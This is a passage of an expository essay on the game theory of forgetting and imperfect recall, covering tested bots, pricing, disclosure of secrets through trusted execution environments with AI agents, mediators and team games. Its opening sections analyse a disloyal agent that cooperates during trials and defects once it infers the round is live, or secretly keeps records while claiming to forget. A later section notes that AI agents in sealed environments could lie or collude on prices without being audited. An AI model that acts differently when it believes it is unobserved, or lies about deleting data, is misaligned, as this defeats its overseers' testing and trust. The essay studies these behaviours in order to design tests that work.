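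*If Alice does not respond*, perhaps because her bank has already signed her up, Bobble is effectively a lone player. It gets 3 with memory and 2 without. The same is true of any player when the others' strategies are fixed, since those strategies then act like chance moves.

*If Bobble can commit itself* in some other way, it has no need to forget. A player who can publicly commit to a strategy never loses by remembering, and the proof is another use of the copying argument:

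1. The player announces a strategy before play and is certain to follow it. The others hear the announcement and then choose their responses.
2. Take the best announcement for the forgetful player. The player with memory can announce a copy of it.
3. Whatever the others do, every path through the tree is as likely under the copy as under the original. Each possible response therefore pays them the same as before, and they have no reason to change it.
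4. The player with memory therefore gets at least as much as the forgetful player, and may have a better announcement available.

(If the others are indifferent between several responses, the proof assumes that they choose the same one in both cases.)

With memory, Bobble can make a better announcement by promising to cooperate in the trial and then with probability ε in the live round. Alice's expected payoff is ε whether she trusts it or not. If she chooses to trust it, Bobble averages 2ε + 3(1 − ε) = 3 − ε, compared with 2 from its best promise without memory. But Alice gains nothing from this deal, and would much rather have a forgetful bot than one that can commit to any strategy it likes. Forgetting is a crude form of commitment because it forces Bobble to act the same way in both rounds, which happens to suit Alice in this game.

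A player's maxmin value is the highest payoff it can guarantee itself against the worst possible response from the other side. Forgetting can't raise this value in any game, because a player with memory can copy whichever strategy gave the forgetful player its guarantee. So a player in a zero-sum game who cares about this guarantee has no strategic reason to forget.

Alice may be able to solve the problem herself by making the number of trials random. Suppose each round is the live one with probability *q*, regardless of how many trials came before it. Bobble then can't tell whether the current round is live, even if it remembers every earlier one. Chen and colleagues show that Bobble does best to cooperate throughout if *T* is below 1/*q*. This is the same threshold as for the forgetful Bobble, with *q* in place of 1/(*n* + 1).

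But Alice has to stick to her lottery. Chen and colleagues also study a tester who does not know whether an agent is loyal, cannot commit to a lottery and can run only a limited number of trials. A disloyal agent that remembers past rounds can behave perfectly in every trial, then defect in the round after the last possible trial, which it knows is live. The tester therefore learns nothing from testing such an agent, but trials can still expose one that forgets.

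If the forgetting is not credible, Alice has no reason to act on it. Bobble gets 2 if it forgets and 3 if it secretly keeps a record, so either kind of bot would claim to forget. Schlegel and Sun point out that people cannot prove they have forgotten something, and that software could keep a hidden copy unless some technology prevents it.

Deleting the record may not be enough either, because Bobble might work out from its surroundings that the trial is over. Return to the game with *n* trials and suppose that in each round, Bobble gets a hint about whether it is live, and that the hint is right nine times out of ten. The live round produces the hint "live" with probability 0.9, and each trial produces it with probability 0.1. A Bobble that sees this hint will cooperate only if 0.9*T* ≤ 0.9 + 0.1*n*, or

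*T* ≤ 1 + *n*/9.

Deterrence now takes nine trials instead of one. If a hint could prove that the round was live, no number of trials would be enough. Chen and colleagues find something similar for a tester who can commit to a policy in advance. With enough trials, the tester can still catch a disloyal agent almost every time, provided that every hint also appears in trials with at least some minimum probability.

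### The forgetful monopolist

Alice is better off because Bobble forgets, but a player's forgetting does not always help the other side. Schlegel and Sun show this with an example they credit to the computer engineer Wei Dai.

A pharmacy sees the same customer on two days. He wants at most one unit of a drug each day and cannot store it. A unit is worth *v* to him on both days, and the pharmacy knows only that *v* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Supplying the drug costs the pharmacy nothing.

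Consider first a seller who remembers whether the customer bought on the first day. A purchase suggests that *v* is high, so the seller will raise the price on the second day. The customer anticipates this and may refuse a first-day price he would otherwise accept. Suppose he buys on the first day only if *v* is at least some cutoff *c*, where *c* ≥ 0.5.

- After a purchase, the seller knows that *v* lies between *c* and 1, and the best price on the second day is *c*.
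- After a refusal, the seller knows that *v* lies between 0 and *c*, and the best price is *c*/2.
- A customer with *v* exactly equal to *c* gains nothing on the second day if he has already bought, and gains *c*/2 if he has waited. He is indifferent only if the price on the first day is also *c*/2.

The seller's expected revenue over the two days is therefore

(*c*/2)(1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *c*) + (*c*/2)(*c*/2) = 1.5*c* − 1.25*c*²,

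which is highest at *c* = 0.6. The seller charges 0.30 on the first day and doubles the price if the customer buys. Customers who value the drug at between 0.30 and 0.60 turn it down on the first day, although it is worth more to them than it costs.

A seller who forgets the customer overnight treats him as a stranger each day. The best price for a stranger is 0.50, which is accepted half the time. The customer has no reason to refuse an acceptable price on the first day, because buying then cannot affect what he pays on the second.

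Schlegel and Sun compare the seller's revenue in the two cases. We can also compare the customer's surplus, which is the value of what he buys minus what he pays. When the seller remembers, a customer with *v* above 0.6 buys twice and gains 2*v* − 0.9, and one with *v* between 0.3 and 0.6 buys once and gains *v* − 0.3. Averaged over all possible customers, the surplus is 0.28 + 0.045 = 0.325. When the seller forgets, a customer with *v* above 0.5 gains 2*v* − 1, and the average is 0.25.

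| | Seller remembers | Seller forgets |
|---|---|---|
| Price on the first day | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Price on the second day | 0.60 after a purchase, otherwise 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Seller's revenue | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Customer's surplus | 0.325 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.775 | 0.75 |

The seller gains 0.05 by forgetting and the customer loses 0.075, so together they are worse off. No customer benefits, and those who value the drug at more than 0.30 lose. The customer can trust a forgetful seller not to use his purchase against him, but as a result he pays a higher price on the first day. In this model, a rule that made sellers delete purchase histories would protect customers' privacy but cost them money.

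The seller's gain depends on the same four conditions as Bobble's. If the customer never thinks about the second day, he buys whenever the price is below *v*, and a seller with a memory can take advantage of this. That seller's best first price is 4/7, which brings in total revenue of 4/7, or about 0.57, more than the forgetful seller earns. A seller who can commit to both prices in advance would charge 0.50 each day and earn 0.50 in total, with or without a memory.

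The seller also has a motive to cheat. Suppose the customer believes the seller forgets, but the seller secretly keeps a record. After a refusal at 0.50, the seller can offer 0.25 on the second day and sell to half of those who refused, which raises revenue to about 0.56. Once customers expected this discount, some would refuse on the first day to get it.

### Forgetting as protection against threats

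Forgetting can also replace a commitment not to give in. Schlegel and Sun describe a buyer haggling over a rug worth $12,000 to him and $2,000 to the seller. The seller asks for $10,000 and the buyer offers $4,000. Each suspects the other may be a stubborn type who will never compromise. In the usual equilibrium, both pretend to be stubborn, and each gives in at a random moment if the other has not done so first. The pretence becomes more convincing the longer one of them holds out, but the delay leaves both worse off.

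A reputation of this kind works only on someone who remembers how long the other has held out. Schlegel and Sun let the buyer take the pill in front of the seller, after which the buyer no longer knows how long he has been waiting. They construct an equilibrium in which the seller concludes that waiting is pointless and accepts $4,000. This avoids the delay and gives the buyer $8,000 of the $10,000 at stake. The result is weaker than the one for Bobble because they don't show that this outcome is the only one possible, and it depends on the seller believing that a forgetful buyer will hold out forever.

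Sometimes one player's forgetting helps only if others forget too. In another of their examples, a gang extorts a different business every day. The owner offers a large or a small payment, and the gang accepts it or kills the owner. Owners fear that the gang may be reckless enough to kill anyone who offers too little, and a calculating gang will kill to maintain that fear. If only one owner takes the pill and forgets the earlier murders, he is no safer, because the gang would still kill him to frighten the next owner. If all the owners take the pill together and the gang sees it, killing one owner no longer frightens the others, so there is an equilibrium in which owners make small offers and the gang accepts them.

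### When information hurts

Economists knew long before the work on recall that information can hurt a player when others are involved. Berker and colleagues cite Jack Hirshleifer (1971) and Bruno Bassan and colleagues (2003). Insurance is a standard example. Suppose a storm is about to destroy the crop of one of two farmers, each equally likely to be hit, and the surviving crop will be worth 100. Both farmers dislike risk, so they would gladly agree to share the surviving crop and have 50 each for certain.

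Now suppose one farmer sees an accurate forecast before they sign, and the other knows this. The informed farmer will sign only if the storm is going to hit his own field. His neighbour realises this and refuses to sign. Each is left with an even chance of 100 or nothing, so, judged before the forecast arrives, both are worse off because one of them is better informed. Like a Bobble that remembers, the informed farmer cannot promise to ignore what he knows. He could save the deal by committing to it before he looks at the forecast, or by forgetting the forecast in a way his neighbour can verify.

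If both farmers see the forecast, a promise from one is not enough, because the other may now refuse. The proof that memory cannot hurt a committed player also applies to new information, but only if nobody else's information changes.

In a game tree, new information and restored memory look alike because both split a player's information sets. In practice, it is easier to avoid learning something than to prove having forgotten it. The farmer can leave the forecast sealed in front of his neighbour, but once he has read it, he has to convince his neighbour that he no longer knows what it said.

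## Deleting information so that others will share it

Someone buying a secret has much the same problem as the farmer who has read the forecast. The buyer wants to see the secret before paying, but the owner won't show it because the buyer can't unlearn it. If the buyer could reliably forget whatever they decided not to buy, the owner could safely show it.

### Arrow's disclosure paradox

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out that a buyer does not know what a piece of information is worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost". Complete property rights would solve the problem, but Arrow thought they were impossible because any productive use of information reveals some of it. He suggested that buyers might instead pay the average value of information of that kind.

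Schlegel and Sun argue that pricing information at its average value drives away the sellers with the best information, which lowers the average and drives away more sellers, until the market collapses. Whether it collapses depends on what sellers can earn without selling. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each seller can earn a fraction α of their information's value without selling it. At a price *p*, only sellers with values up to *p*/α want to sell, and their information is worth *p*/(2α) on average. If α is above 1/2, this is less than *p*, so buyers lose money at any price and the market collapses. If α is below 1/2, a price of 1/2 keeps every seller in the market, although buyers then pay the same price whatever the information is worth.

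### Inspect, decide, forget

Schlegel and Sun's remedy uses the pill that erases chosen memories. Their seller is an American agent in Moscow who wants to sell the KGB a list of his colleagues' names. The KGB will not pay for a list it has not checked. They proceed as follows:

1. The KGB pays in advance, for example through an intermediary.
2. The agent hands over the list and stays in custody while the KGB checks it.
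3. If the KGB is satisfied, he keeps the money and leaves.
4. If not, the KGB officers take the pill and forget the names. He then returns the money, and they release him once they have it.

If the KGB rejects the list, it ends up with its money and no names, so it can no longer gain by pretending to be dissatisfied. It buys whenever the list is worth at least the price, so the agent can safely show it the list. The KGB can also make the agent take the pill so that he cannot sell the same names to someone else.

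Schlegel and Sun define the pill formally as an extra move, X. In a simple game, player 1 chooses A or B, and player 2 sees the choice before making his own. If player 2 can use X, and does, his information sets after A and after B merge into one, and he has to choose without knowing what player 1 did. In general, X works like this:

- The other players see the move, and it does not change anyone's payoffs.
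- A player who does not use X keeps his original information sets. He always knows whether he has used it.
- X can merge his later information sets but cannot split them, and what he has forgotten does not come back.
- He can use it only once. He can take it after learning something, or beforehand so as not to retain what he is about to learn.

This reverses the perfect-recall refinement, except that here the player chooses whether to forget, and the others can respond to that choice.

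Even after forgetting the names, KGB officers who remember rejecting the list can infer that it was not worth the price. Similar inferences can defeat deletion in the medical AI system that Tewolde and colleagues describe, which looks for blood donors. People are reluctant to tell it about their health unless it deletes its data on those it rejects. But anyone who knows who applied and who was accepted can work out who was rejected, and may guess why. The system would also have to hide who applied, or reject some suitable donors at random so that a rejection reveals less.

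### Trusted execution environments

People cannot take such a pill, but a program can handle a secret for them and then delete it. A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest, so that even the machine's owner and operating system cannot see or alter what happens inside. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) describes these environments as a way to protect data while it is in use, since encryption already protects data in storage and in transit.

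With *remote attestation*, the hardware gives someone elsewhere a cryptographic proof that a particular program is running, unaltered, in a genuine environment. Someone still has to inspect the code to check that the program deletes what it should, and the proof doesn't rule out flaws in the hardware.

In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) use such an environment to carry out a non-disclosure agreement with AI agents. An inventor and an investor each send an agent into it. The inventor's agent reveals the invention, and the two agents bargain over a price. If both accept, the environment releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either refuses, it deletes the whole session. The investor never sees an invention he does not buy, so no person has to forget anything. In game theory, the investor and his agent together act as one player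 with imperfect recall.

In the model, an invention is worth ω to the two of them together, and the inventor can earn αω without the investor. If the inventor reveals it in an ordinary meeting, the investor can take it without paying. The inventor therefore reveals nothing and earns αω, while the investor gets 0. In the secure environment, the agents split the gain from trade equally, which gives a price of

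θω, where θ = (1 + α)/2.

For an invention worth 100 with α = 0.4, the inventor earns 40 alone. With the agents, the price is 70 and the investor keeps 30. Stephenson and colleagues prove that full disclosure and a sale at this price is the only equilibrium outcome if the agents serve their owners perfectly and the environment is secure enough for an invention of that value. The agents must also be able to judge what the invention is worth.

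### Hidden copies and leaks

Attestation deals with the most obvious way to cheat, running a program that secretly keeps a copy. It does not stop *side-channel attacks*, which recover secrets from traces such as a program's timing or its pattern of memory use. Schlegel and Sun cite several successful such attacks. Programmers can disguise memory use and write code more carefully, but some risk remains. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, covers the limits of both the environments and attestation, along with the risks that remain for users even if providers follow its guidelines.

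Stephenson and colleagues respond by making theft unprofitable. They encrypt the secret and divide it among five providers, so that any three can recover it together but two cannot. Three providers who steal it gain ω/3 each if they get away with it. If they are caught, which happens with probability *d*, each loses *C*. Theft does not pay if

(1 − *d*)ω/3 ≤ *dC*, or ω ≤ 3*dC*/(1 − *d*).

They put *d* at 4.4% and *C* at $7.5 billion, which is enough to protect secrets worth up to about $1 billion. They call their assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and the limit is sensitive to them. They get 4.4% by assuming that a conspiracy is much easier to detect than three separate breaches. If each provider independently had a 0.5% chance of being caught, *d* would be only 1.5% and the limit would fall to about $340 million. The value ω should also include every other secret that the same breach would expose.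 The threat of losing future business deters the providers but not outside hackers.

### Agents that make mistakes

Stephenson and colleagues argue that the arrangement still works when agents make mistakes, because the investor can cap what his agent may spend and the inventor's agent can reject low offers. Their calculations suggest this protection is limited. The inventor's agent rejects anything below θω, so if the investor's agent is as likely to offer less than θω as more, half of all deals fail, however small the errors. If the errors are small, the investor can solve this by offering slightly more than θω.

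Large errors can give the investor an expected loss. Suppose inventions are worth between 0 and 1, the error can be as large as 2θ in either direction, and the investor caps the price at θ. His expected payoff is then (6 − 11θ)/24, which is positive only if θ is below 6/11. Since θ = (1 + α)/2, this means the inventor, working alone, could earn less than 1/11 of the invention's value. But with θ = 0.6, the investor still gains if errors stay below 0.6.

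Agents may also disclose too little. A language model cannot observe where it is running and has to rely on its input. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models act as sellers' agents for ten inventions. Another model scored how much each reply disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| What the agent learned about its environment | Average disclosure |
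|---|---|
| A statement that it was not secure | 0.30 |
| A statement that it was secure | 0.45 |
| The same statement, and an attestation that passed | 0.47 |
| The same statement, and an attestation that failed | 0.09 |

A failed attestation reduced disclosure in all ten models. A passed one increased it in seven and reduced it in three, compared with the statement alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. The models therefore responded consistently to signs of danger but not to signs of safety, and the gains in the theorem depend on the latter. Bottazzi and Park assume that greater disclosure means an agent feels more secure, but an agent might also hold back as a bargaining tactic. An inventor could avoid much of the problem by checking the attestation personally and then instructing the agent to disclose everything.

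The experiment did not use a real secure environment, partly because nobody could then have read the replies to score them. The same secrecy would make it harder to investigate whether an agent had lied, or whether two companies' agents had agreed to fix prices. Attestation would help somewhat, since it can show which program ran. That may be enough for a simple program with predictable behaviour, but it reveals much less about what a language model said, since a model can say almost anything. Companies could keep an encrypted record that only a court can open, but the inventor would then have to trust the court, and the deletion would no longer be complete.

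### Forgetting that blunts a threat

Deletion can also protect people from threats that rely on reputation. In Schlegel and Sun's rug example, the buyer offers $4,000 and the seller asks for $10,000. Either of them gains $2,000 by giving in and $8,000 by winning. Each is stubborn with probability π.

Suppose both discount the future at a rate β. Waiting a day costs a player about 2,000β, and he gains an extra $6,000 if the other gives in that day. He is willing to wait only if the other gives in at a rate of at least 2,000β/6,000, or β/3. In equilibrium both give in at exactly this rate, and anyone still holding out at time

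*T* = −3 ln(π)/β

must be stubborn. With π = 10% and a discount rate of 10% a day, this takes 69 days. Since giving in at once is as good as waiting, a player who isn't stubborn expects only $2,000 from the whole contest.

A seller who accepts $4,000 immediately because he has seen the buyer take the pill also gets $2,000, so he is no worse off, and the buyer gets $8,000. But Schlegel and Sun's argument has a weak point. A forgetful buyer still knows that he has no deal yet. If every seller who isn't stubborn gives in at once, one who keeps haggling is probably stubborn, and the buyer would do better to pay $10,000 eventually than to hold out forever. A seller who expects this has a reason to wait. The equilibrium therefore seems to require stubborn sellers to be rare enough that the buyer never gains by giving in.

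Forgetting sometimes has to be collective to help, as with the gang that extorts a different business every day. Suppose a large payment is 10 and a small one is 2. If a calculating gang accepts a small offer, every later owner learns that it is not reckless and offers 2 as well. If it kills the owner instead, it loses 2 today but keeps each later owner paying 10 instead of 2. The gang has the same incentive to kill today's owner if he alone has forgotten the earlier murders, so he gains nothing by forgetting.

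If all the owners forget, and the gang knows it, the gang loses 2 by committing a murder and gains nothing. With these numbers, killing would be worthwhile again if even one later owner remembered. The owners also have to forget any future murders, because news of another one would restore the gang's reputation.

Their plan is dangerous if the gang really is reckless. When everyone remembered, they all paid 10 and nobody died. Now each owner offers 2, the gang kills him, and the next owner makes the same mistake because he has no record of the killing. Collective forgetting makes sense only if the owners are fairly sure that the gang is bluffing.

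### Mediators who keep secrets apart

A mediator can help people coordinate by giving each of them private advice. A ride-sharing company, for example, might tell each driver where to look for passengers, though drivers can ignore the advice. Drivers may tell the company more if it cannot pass their information on to other drivers.

*Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2022) models the mediator as an extra player. If the mediator remembers only its exchange with the player it is currently advising, it has imperfect recall, because it can't use what one player told it when it advises another. The result is a standard solution concept, *extensive-form correlated equilibrium*.

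This limit on memory has two drawbacks. First, finding the best equilibrium with a forgetful mediator is NP-hard, so the time required probably grows exponentially in the worst case. With a mediator who remembers everything, the time grows only polynomially, given a mild condition on what players can say. Second, forgetting can lower payoffs. In one of Zhang and Sandholm's small ride-sharing games, the best total payoff was 7.176 with the forgetful mediator, about 5.5% below the 7.594 with one who remembers. The mediator who remembers does better because it can leak useful information from one player to another.

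These results assume that players can withhold information but not lie. In a game between a smuggler and a sheriff, the best total was 9.078 with a forgetful mediator and 10.000 with one that had memory. When players could lie to the mediator with memory, the best total fell to 0.820. Lying caused the drop, since memory alone cannot worsen the best result for a mediator, or any other player, who can commit in advance.

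Zhang and Sandholm conclude that many applications should use mediators with full memory. That seems right when players trust the mediator to follow its announced policy. Otherwise, players may share information only if they believe the mediator will forget it. Schlegel and Sun give the example of an auctioneer who could later exploit the losing bids but can rule this out by credibly forgetting them.

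*Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2019) applies the same reasoning to AI systems that serve many users. A system that remembers and shares everything raises privacy and security concerns, and it may not act in the interest of the user it is serving. Designers could erase its memory each time it starts working for someone new, and Conitzer suggests that we might then think of it as several agents instead of one.

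In one of his examples, a driving assistant intervenes only in dangerous situations and keeps no records. Half the drivers are careful and get into one such situation, while the other half are careless and get into two. One intervention in three involves a careful driver, so a "thirder" assistant would put the chance that the driver is careful at 1/3 every time it intervenes. With a record, it would put the chance at 1/2 the first time and know the second time that the driver was careless. Keeping no records protects the driver's privacy, but if there is a crash, investigators have no history of earlier interventions.

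## A team against an adversary as one player who forgets

Conitzer suggests thinking of one AI system as several agents if its designers erase its memory between users. Game theorists do the reverse in *adversarial team games*, where they treat several people as one player who forgets. These are zero-sum games between two sides, at least one of which has several members with the same payoff but different information.

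Carminati and colleagues give bridge as an example. Two partners play against two others, and each player at first sees only their own cards. Partners can agree beforehand what their bids will mean, but once play begins they can communicate only through bids and cards that their opponents also see. Poker players who secretly collude and split their winnings equally are also a team. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) mentions security agencies that guard the same site but cannot share information.

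### The coordinator game

Carminati and colleagues turn a team game into a two-player game in three steps:

1. Keep the tree, the chance moves and all the information sets as they are.
2. Replace the members of each team with one imaginary player, the *coordinator*, who acts at every information set that belonged to any of them.
3. Give the coordinator the sum of the members' payoffs.

Suppose North has a strong or a weak hand and makes a bid, and then South bids without seeing North's hand. The coordinator sees North's hand when acting for North but forgets it when acting for South. One of South's information sets can therefore contain two nodes that the coordinator reached through different experiences, "saw a strong hand, then bid" and "saw a weak hand, then bid". The coordinator has imperfect recall, although North and South each remember everything they knew.

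The construction also works in reverse. We can turn any two-player zero-sum game with imperfect recall but no absentmindedness into a team game by giving each of a player's information sets to a different team member and dividing the player's payoff equally among the members. Each member acts at most once and so has nothing to forget, and the team's coordinator game is the original game. For example, a forgetful player with 20 information sets is equivalent to a team of 20 people.

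Strategies translate as follows:

| Team | Coordinator |
|---|---|
| Each member follows a fixed plan | Pure strategy |
| Members randomise independently | Behavioural strategy |
| Members draw a joint plan at random before play | Mixed strategy |

The second row relies on Kuhn's theorem, which applies because each member has perfect recall.

One coordinator can stand in for a team only if its members want the same thing. Zhang (2026), in *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities*, gives an example with two teammates who can each be cautious or daring. Both get 6 if both are cautious, and 0 if both are daring. If only one is daring, that one gets 7 and the other gets 2. A coordinator maximizing their total payoff would tell both to be cautious, for a total of 12. But each teammate could then get 7 instead of 6 by being daring while the other stays cautious.

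### What a team can guarantee

Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, studied teams whose members randomise independently. If member *i* uses strategy *xᵢ*, the adversary uses *y*, and the team's payoff is *u*, the best the team can guarantee is

max over *x*₁, …, *xₖ* of [ min over *y* of *u*(*x*₁, …, *xₖ*, *y*) ].

A *team-maxmin equilibrium* (TME) consists of team strategies that achieve this maximum and a suitable strategy for the adversary.

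Celli and Gatti define the *team-maxmin equilibrium with correlation* (TMECor) for teams that can draw a joint plan at random before play. Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, describes the members writing several joint plans, sealing each in an envelope and picking one envelope at random just before the game. They do not even have to meet for the draw. They could feed the time on a shared clock into the same random number generator, provided that the adversary can't do the same. (Bridge partners have less freedom, because their opponents are generally entitled to know what their bids mean.)

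The heads-or-tails calling game becomes a team game if two teammates make one call each and neither hears the other. They win 1 if their calls match each other but differ from the face the opponent named. They can guarantee 1/4 with independent coins and 1/2 with a shared one, which are the TME and TMECor values, respectively.

Farina uses an equivalent game with three pennies to show that the *minimax theorem* fails for independent teammates. By this theorem, the most that one side can guarantee itself in a two-player zero-sum game with mixed strategies equals the least to which the other side can hold it. Here the teammates can guarantee only 1/4, but an opponent who commits first cannot hold them below 1/2, because they can both call tails if the opponent names heads at least half the time and both call heads otherwise. Committing last is therefore an advantage. Schulman and Vazirani,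 in *The Duality Gap for Two-Team Zero-Sum Games*, measure this advantage when two teams of *k* members face each other. With two actions per player, it can be as large as 2(1 − 2¹⁻ᵏ), which is 0 for single players, 1 for teams of two, and close to 2 for large teams.

The coordinator version of the calling game has no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies. This is compatible with von Stengel and Koller's proof that every team-maxmin strategy is part of a Nash equilibrium of the team game, because a coordinator can change both calls at once, while a teammate can change only one. In the team game, if all three players toss fair coins, none of them can gain by deviating alone.

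*On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) gives a short proof that no Nash equilibrium is better for the team than a TME. In any equilibrium, the adversary limits the team to the least that the team's strategy can earn, which cannot be more than the most any team strategy can guarantee. Some equilibria are much worse than a TME. If both teammates call heads and the opponent names heads, the team gets 0, and neither teammate can improve on this alone.

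### The signalling game

Carminati and colleagues illustrate the difference between TME and TMECor with a three-player game. Chance picks a bit, 0 or 1, with equal probability. Only Player 1 sees the bit, and then publicly announces 0 or 1, truthfully or not. Player 1's teammate, Player 2, and their opponent, Player 3, then both guess the bit. The team gets +1 if Player 2 is right and Player 3 is wrong, and −1 otherwise. If the team wins with probability *w*, its expected payoff is 2*w* − 1.

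*With independent randomising*, the team gets −1/2. After a given announcement, let *r* be the probability that the bit is 1 and *g* the probability that Player 2 guesses 1. In the worst case, the opponent knows the team's strategy and can calculate both.

- If the opponent guesses 0, the team wins with probability *rg*.
- If the opponent guesses 1, the team wins with probability (1 − *r*)(1 − *g*).

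The product of these two probabilities is *r*(1 − *r*) × *g*(1 − *g*), which is at most 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The smaller probability is therefore at most 1/4, and the opponent can choose the guess that leads to it. This holds after either announcement, so the team cannot guarantee more than 2 × 1/4 − 1 = −1/2. It can guarantee −1/2 if Player 1 announces at random and Player 2 guesses at random.

*With a shared secret coin*, the team gets 0. The teammates toss the coin before play. If it lands heads, Player 1 announces the true bit and Player 2 repeats it. If it lands tails, Player 1 announces the opposite and Player 2 reverses it. Player 2 is therefore always right. The opponent, who can't see the coin, hears 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the bit is, so the opponent learns nothing from the announcement and is wrong half the time. The team cannot do better, because an opponent who guesses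 uniformly at random is wrong only half the time whatever the team does.

The coin works like the key to a code. If the opponent learned how it landed, they could decode every announcement, and the team would get −1.

*A coordinator who remembers the bit* also gets 0. They can announce 0 or 1 at random, so that the opponent learns nothing, and then guess the bit they remember. The opponent can again guess at random, which limits the coordinator to winning half the time. Remembering the coin therefore works as well as remembering the bit.

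A coin can replace memory here because Player 1 can send the bit and the coin hides it from the opponent. Celli and Gatti describe a *spy*, a team member who sees what happens but cannot signal it because they have only one available action. Suppose the adversary picks one of ten options, the spy sees which, and a teammate has to name it. A coordinator who remembered what the spy saw would always succeed. The real team succeeds one time in ten, even with a shared coin, because the coin carries no information about what the spy saw.

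The real team would match the coordinator with full memory if its members could talk privately during play. Zhang points out that a team that can always communicate is equivalent to a player with perfect recall, while one that can communicate only before play is equivalent to a player with imperfect recall.

### Why forgetting cannot raise the guarantee

Forgetting gained Bobble Alice's trust, but it cannot raise a team's maxmin value in a zero-sum game if the adversary's information stays the same. The copying argument from the one-player case proves this. Suppose the coordinator remembers more and nothing else changes, so that the adversary has the same strategies as before. The coordinator can copy any of its old behavioural strategies. It can also copy an old mixed strategy by copying each of its pure strategies and drawing the copies with the original probabilities. Each copy has the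 same payoff as the original whatever the adversary does, so both have the same worst case. The maxmin value with more memory is therefore at least as high.

Without absentmindedness, every behavioural strategy also has an equivalent mixed one, so

TME value ≤ TMECor value ≤ value with full memory.

In the signalling game the three values are −1/2, 0 and 0.

Bobble's case was different because Alice's distrust left both of them worse off. In a zero-sum game, any response that hurts the team helps the adversary. A maxmin value already assumes the response that hurts the team most, so the team can't raise it by earning the adversary's trust.

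For teams with a shared coin, the result also covers equilibrium play, because by the minimax theorem every equilibrium gives the team the TMECor value. Teams without a shared coin can end up in an equilibrium worse than the TME, and extra information can create such equilibria. The one-player game with payoffs of 1 and 0.01 becomes an example if two teammates make one choice each and an inactive opponent loses what the team gains. Letting the second teammate see the first choice then adds the equilibrium with a payoff of 0.01.

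We model a team as one player who forgets so that the model accurately reflects who knows what. A coordinator with perfect recall might plan for South's bids to depend on North's hand, and South could not carry out that plan. In the spy example, assuming perfect recall would lead us to predict certain success for a team that succeeds one time in ten. Forgetting restricts the coordinator to plans that the real team can follow, although it makes the best plan much harder to compute.

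### When the adversary can question a member

The proof assumes that the adversary's information does not change, but deleting a team member's memory can change it if the adversary might capture and question that member. Suppose a member hides a document in one of ten places at random, and the adversary then searches one place. The team gets +1 if the document stays hidden and −1 if the adversary finds it. With probability *c*, the adversary captures the member before the search, and the member reveals everything they know.

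- If the member has forgotten the hiding place, the adversary finds the document with probability 1/10, and the team's expected payoff is 0.8.
- If the member remembers it, the adversary finds the document with probability *c* + (1 − *c*)/10, and the expected payoff is 0.8 − 1.8*c*.

With an even chance of capture, forgetting raises the team's guarantee from −0.1 to 0.8.

This does not contradict the proof, because the two cases are different games for the adversary. After capturing a member who remembers, the adversary has ten information sets, one for each hiding place, and can search a different place in each, but it has only one if the member has forgotten. The team would still get 0.8 if the member remembered but could not be made to talk. The team benefits because the adversary doesn't know the hiding place, and the member's forgetting is just a way to ensure that.

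This benefit does not depend on what the adversary believes. A captive who has forgotten the hiding place cannot reveal it, even if the adversary is sure the captive is lying about having forgotten. Bobble's forgetting, by contrast, helped only if Alice knew about it.

Forgetting hurts the team if it still needs the information. Suppose the same member has to fetch the document after the search, and the team now wins only if the member succeeds. The adversary releases any captive in time to do this. The member sees which place the adversary searched and can look in one other place.

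- A member who remembers succeeds with probability (1 − *c*) × 9/10.
- A member who has forgotten succeeds with probability 9/10 × 1/9 = 1/10.

Forgetting is now better only if the chance of capture is above 8/9. The team can do better by also telling a second member, one the adversary cannot reach. If the first member then forgets and the second fetches the document, the team wins nine times out of ten, however likely the first is to be captured.

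### The price of uncorrelation

Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016), in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, measure what a team loses if its members cannot share a coin. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they define

price of uncorrelation = TMECor value ÷ TME value.

They consider games in which everyone chooses one of *m* actions without seeing what the others do. With *n* players, counting the adversary, the price is at most *m*ⁿ⁻². The proof turns the best joint plan into independent strategies:

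1. Let one member choose each action as often as in the joint plan.
2. Let each of the other *n* − 2 members choose at random, with equal probabilities, among the actions they use in the joint plan.
3. If the joint plan includes some combination of actions with probability *P*, the first member now plays their part in it with probability at least *P*, and each of the others with probability at least 1/*m*. The combination therefore occurs with probability at least *P*/*m*ⁿ⁻².
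4. No payoff is negative, so the team keeps at least 1/*m*ⁿ⁻² of what it could guarantee before.

The price reaches this bound when a team wins only if all its members pick the same action as the adversary. Four teammates who each have ten actions win one time in ten with a shared coin and one time in 10,000 with independent choices, so the price is 1,000.

Berker and colleagues point out that the value of recall includes the price of uncorrelation as a special case. In the games above, a coordinator only has their own earlier moves to remember, and a shared coin works just as well as remembering them. When team members also observe things during play, we can split the value of recall into two factors, the gain from adding a shared coin and the further gain from full memory. The table gives the probability of winning in the games discussed so far and in a version of the spy game where two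 teammates must both name the adversary's choice.

| Game | Independent | Shared coin | Full memory | Gain from coin | Further gain from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling game | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| Signalling game | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| Spy and one teammate, ten options | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Spy and two teammates, ten options | 1/100 | 1/10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Celli and Gatti give examples of how large these gains can be in a game tree with *L* leaves. A shared coin multiplies the payoff of independent teammates by up to *L*/4, and private communication multiplies the payoff of a team that already has a coin by up to √*L*. Together, the coin and communication multiply the payoff of independent teammates by up to *L*/2.

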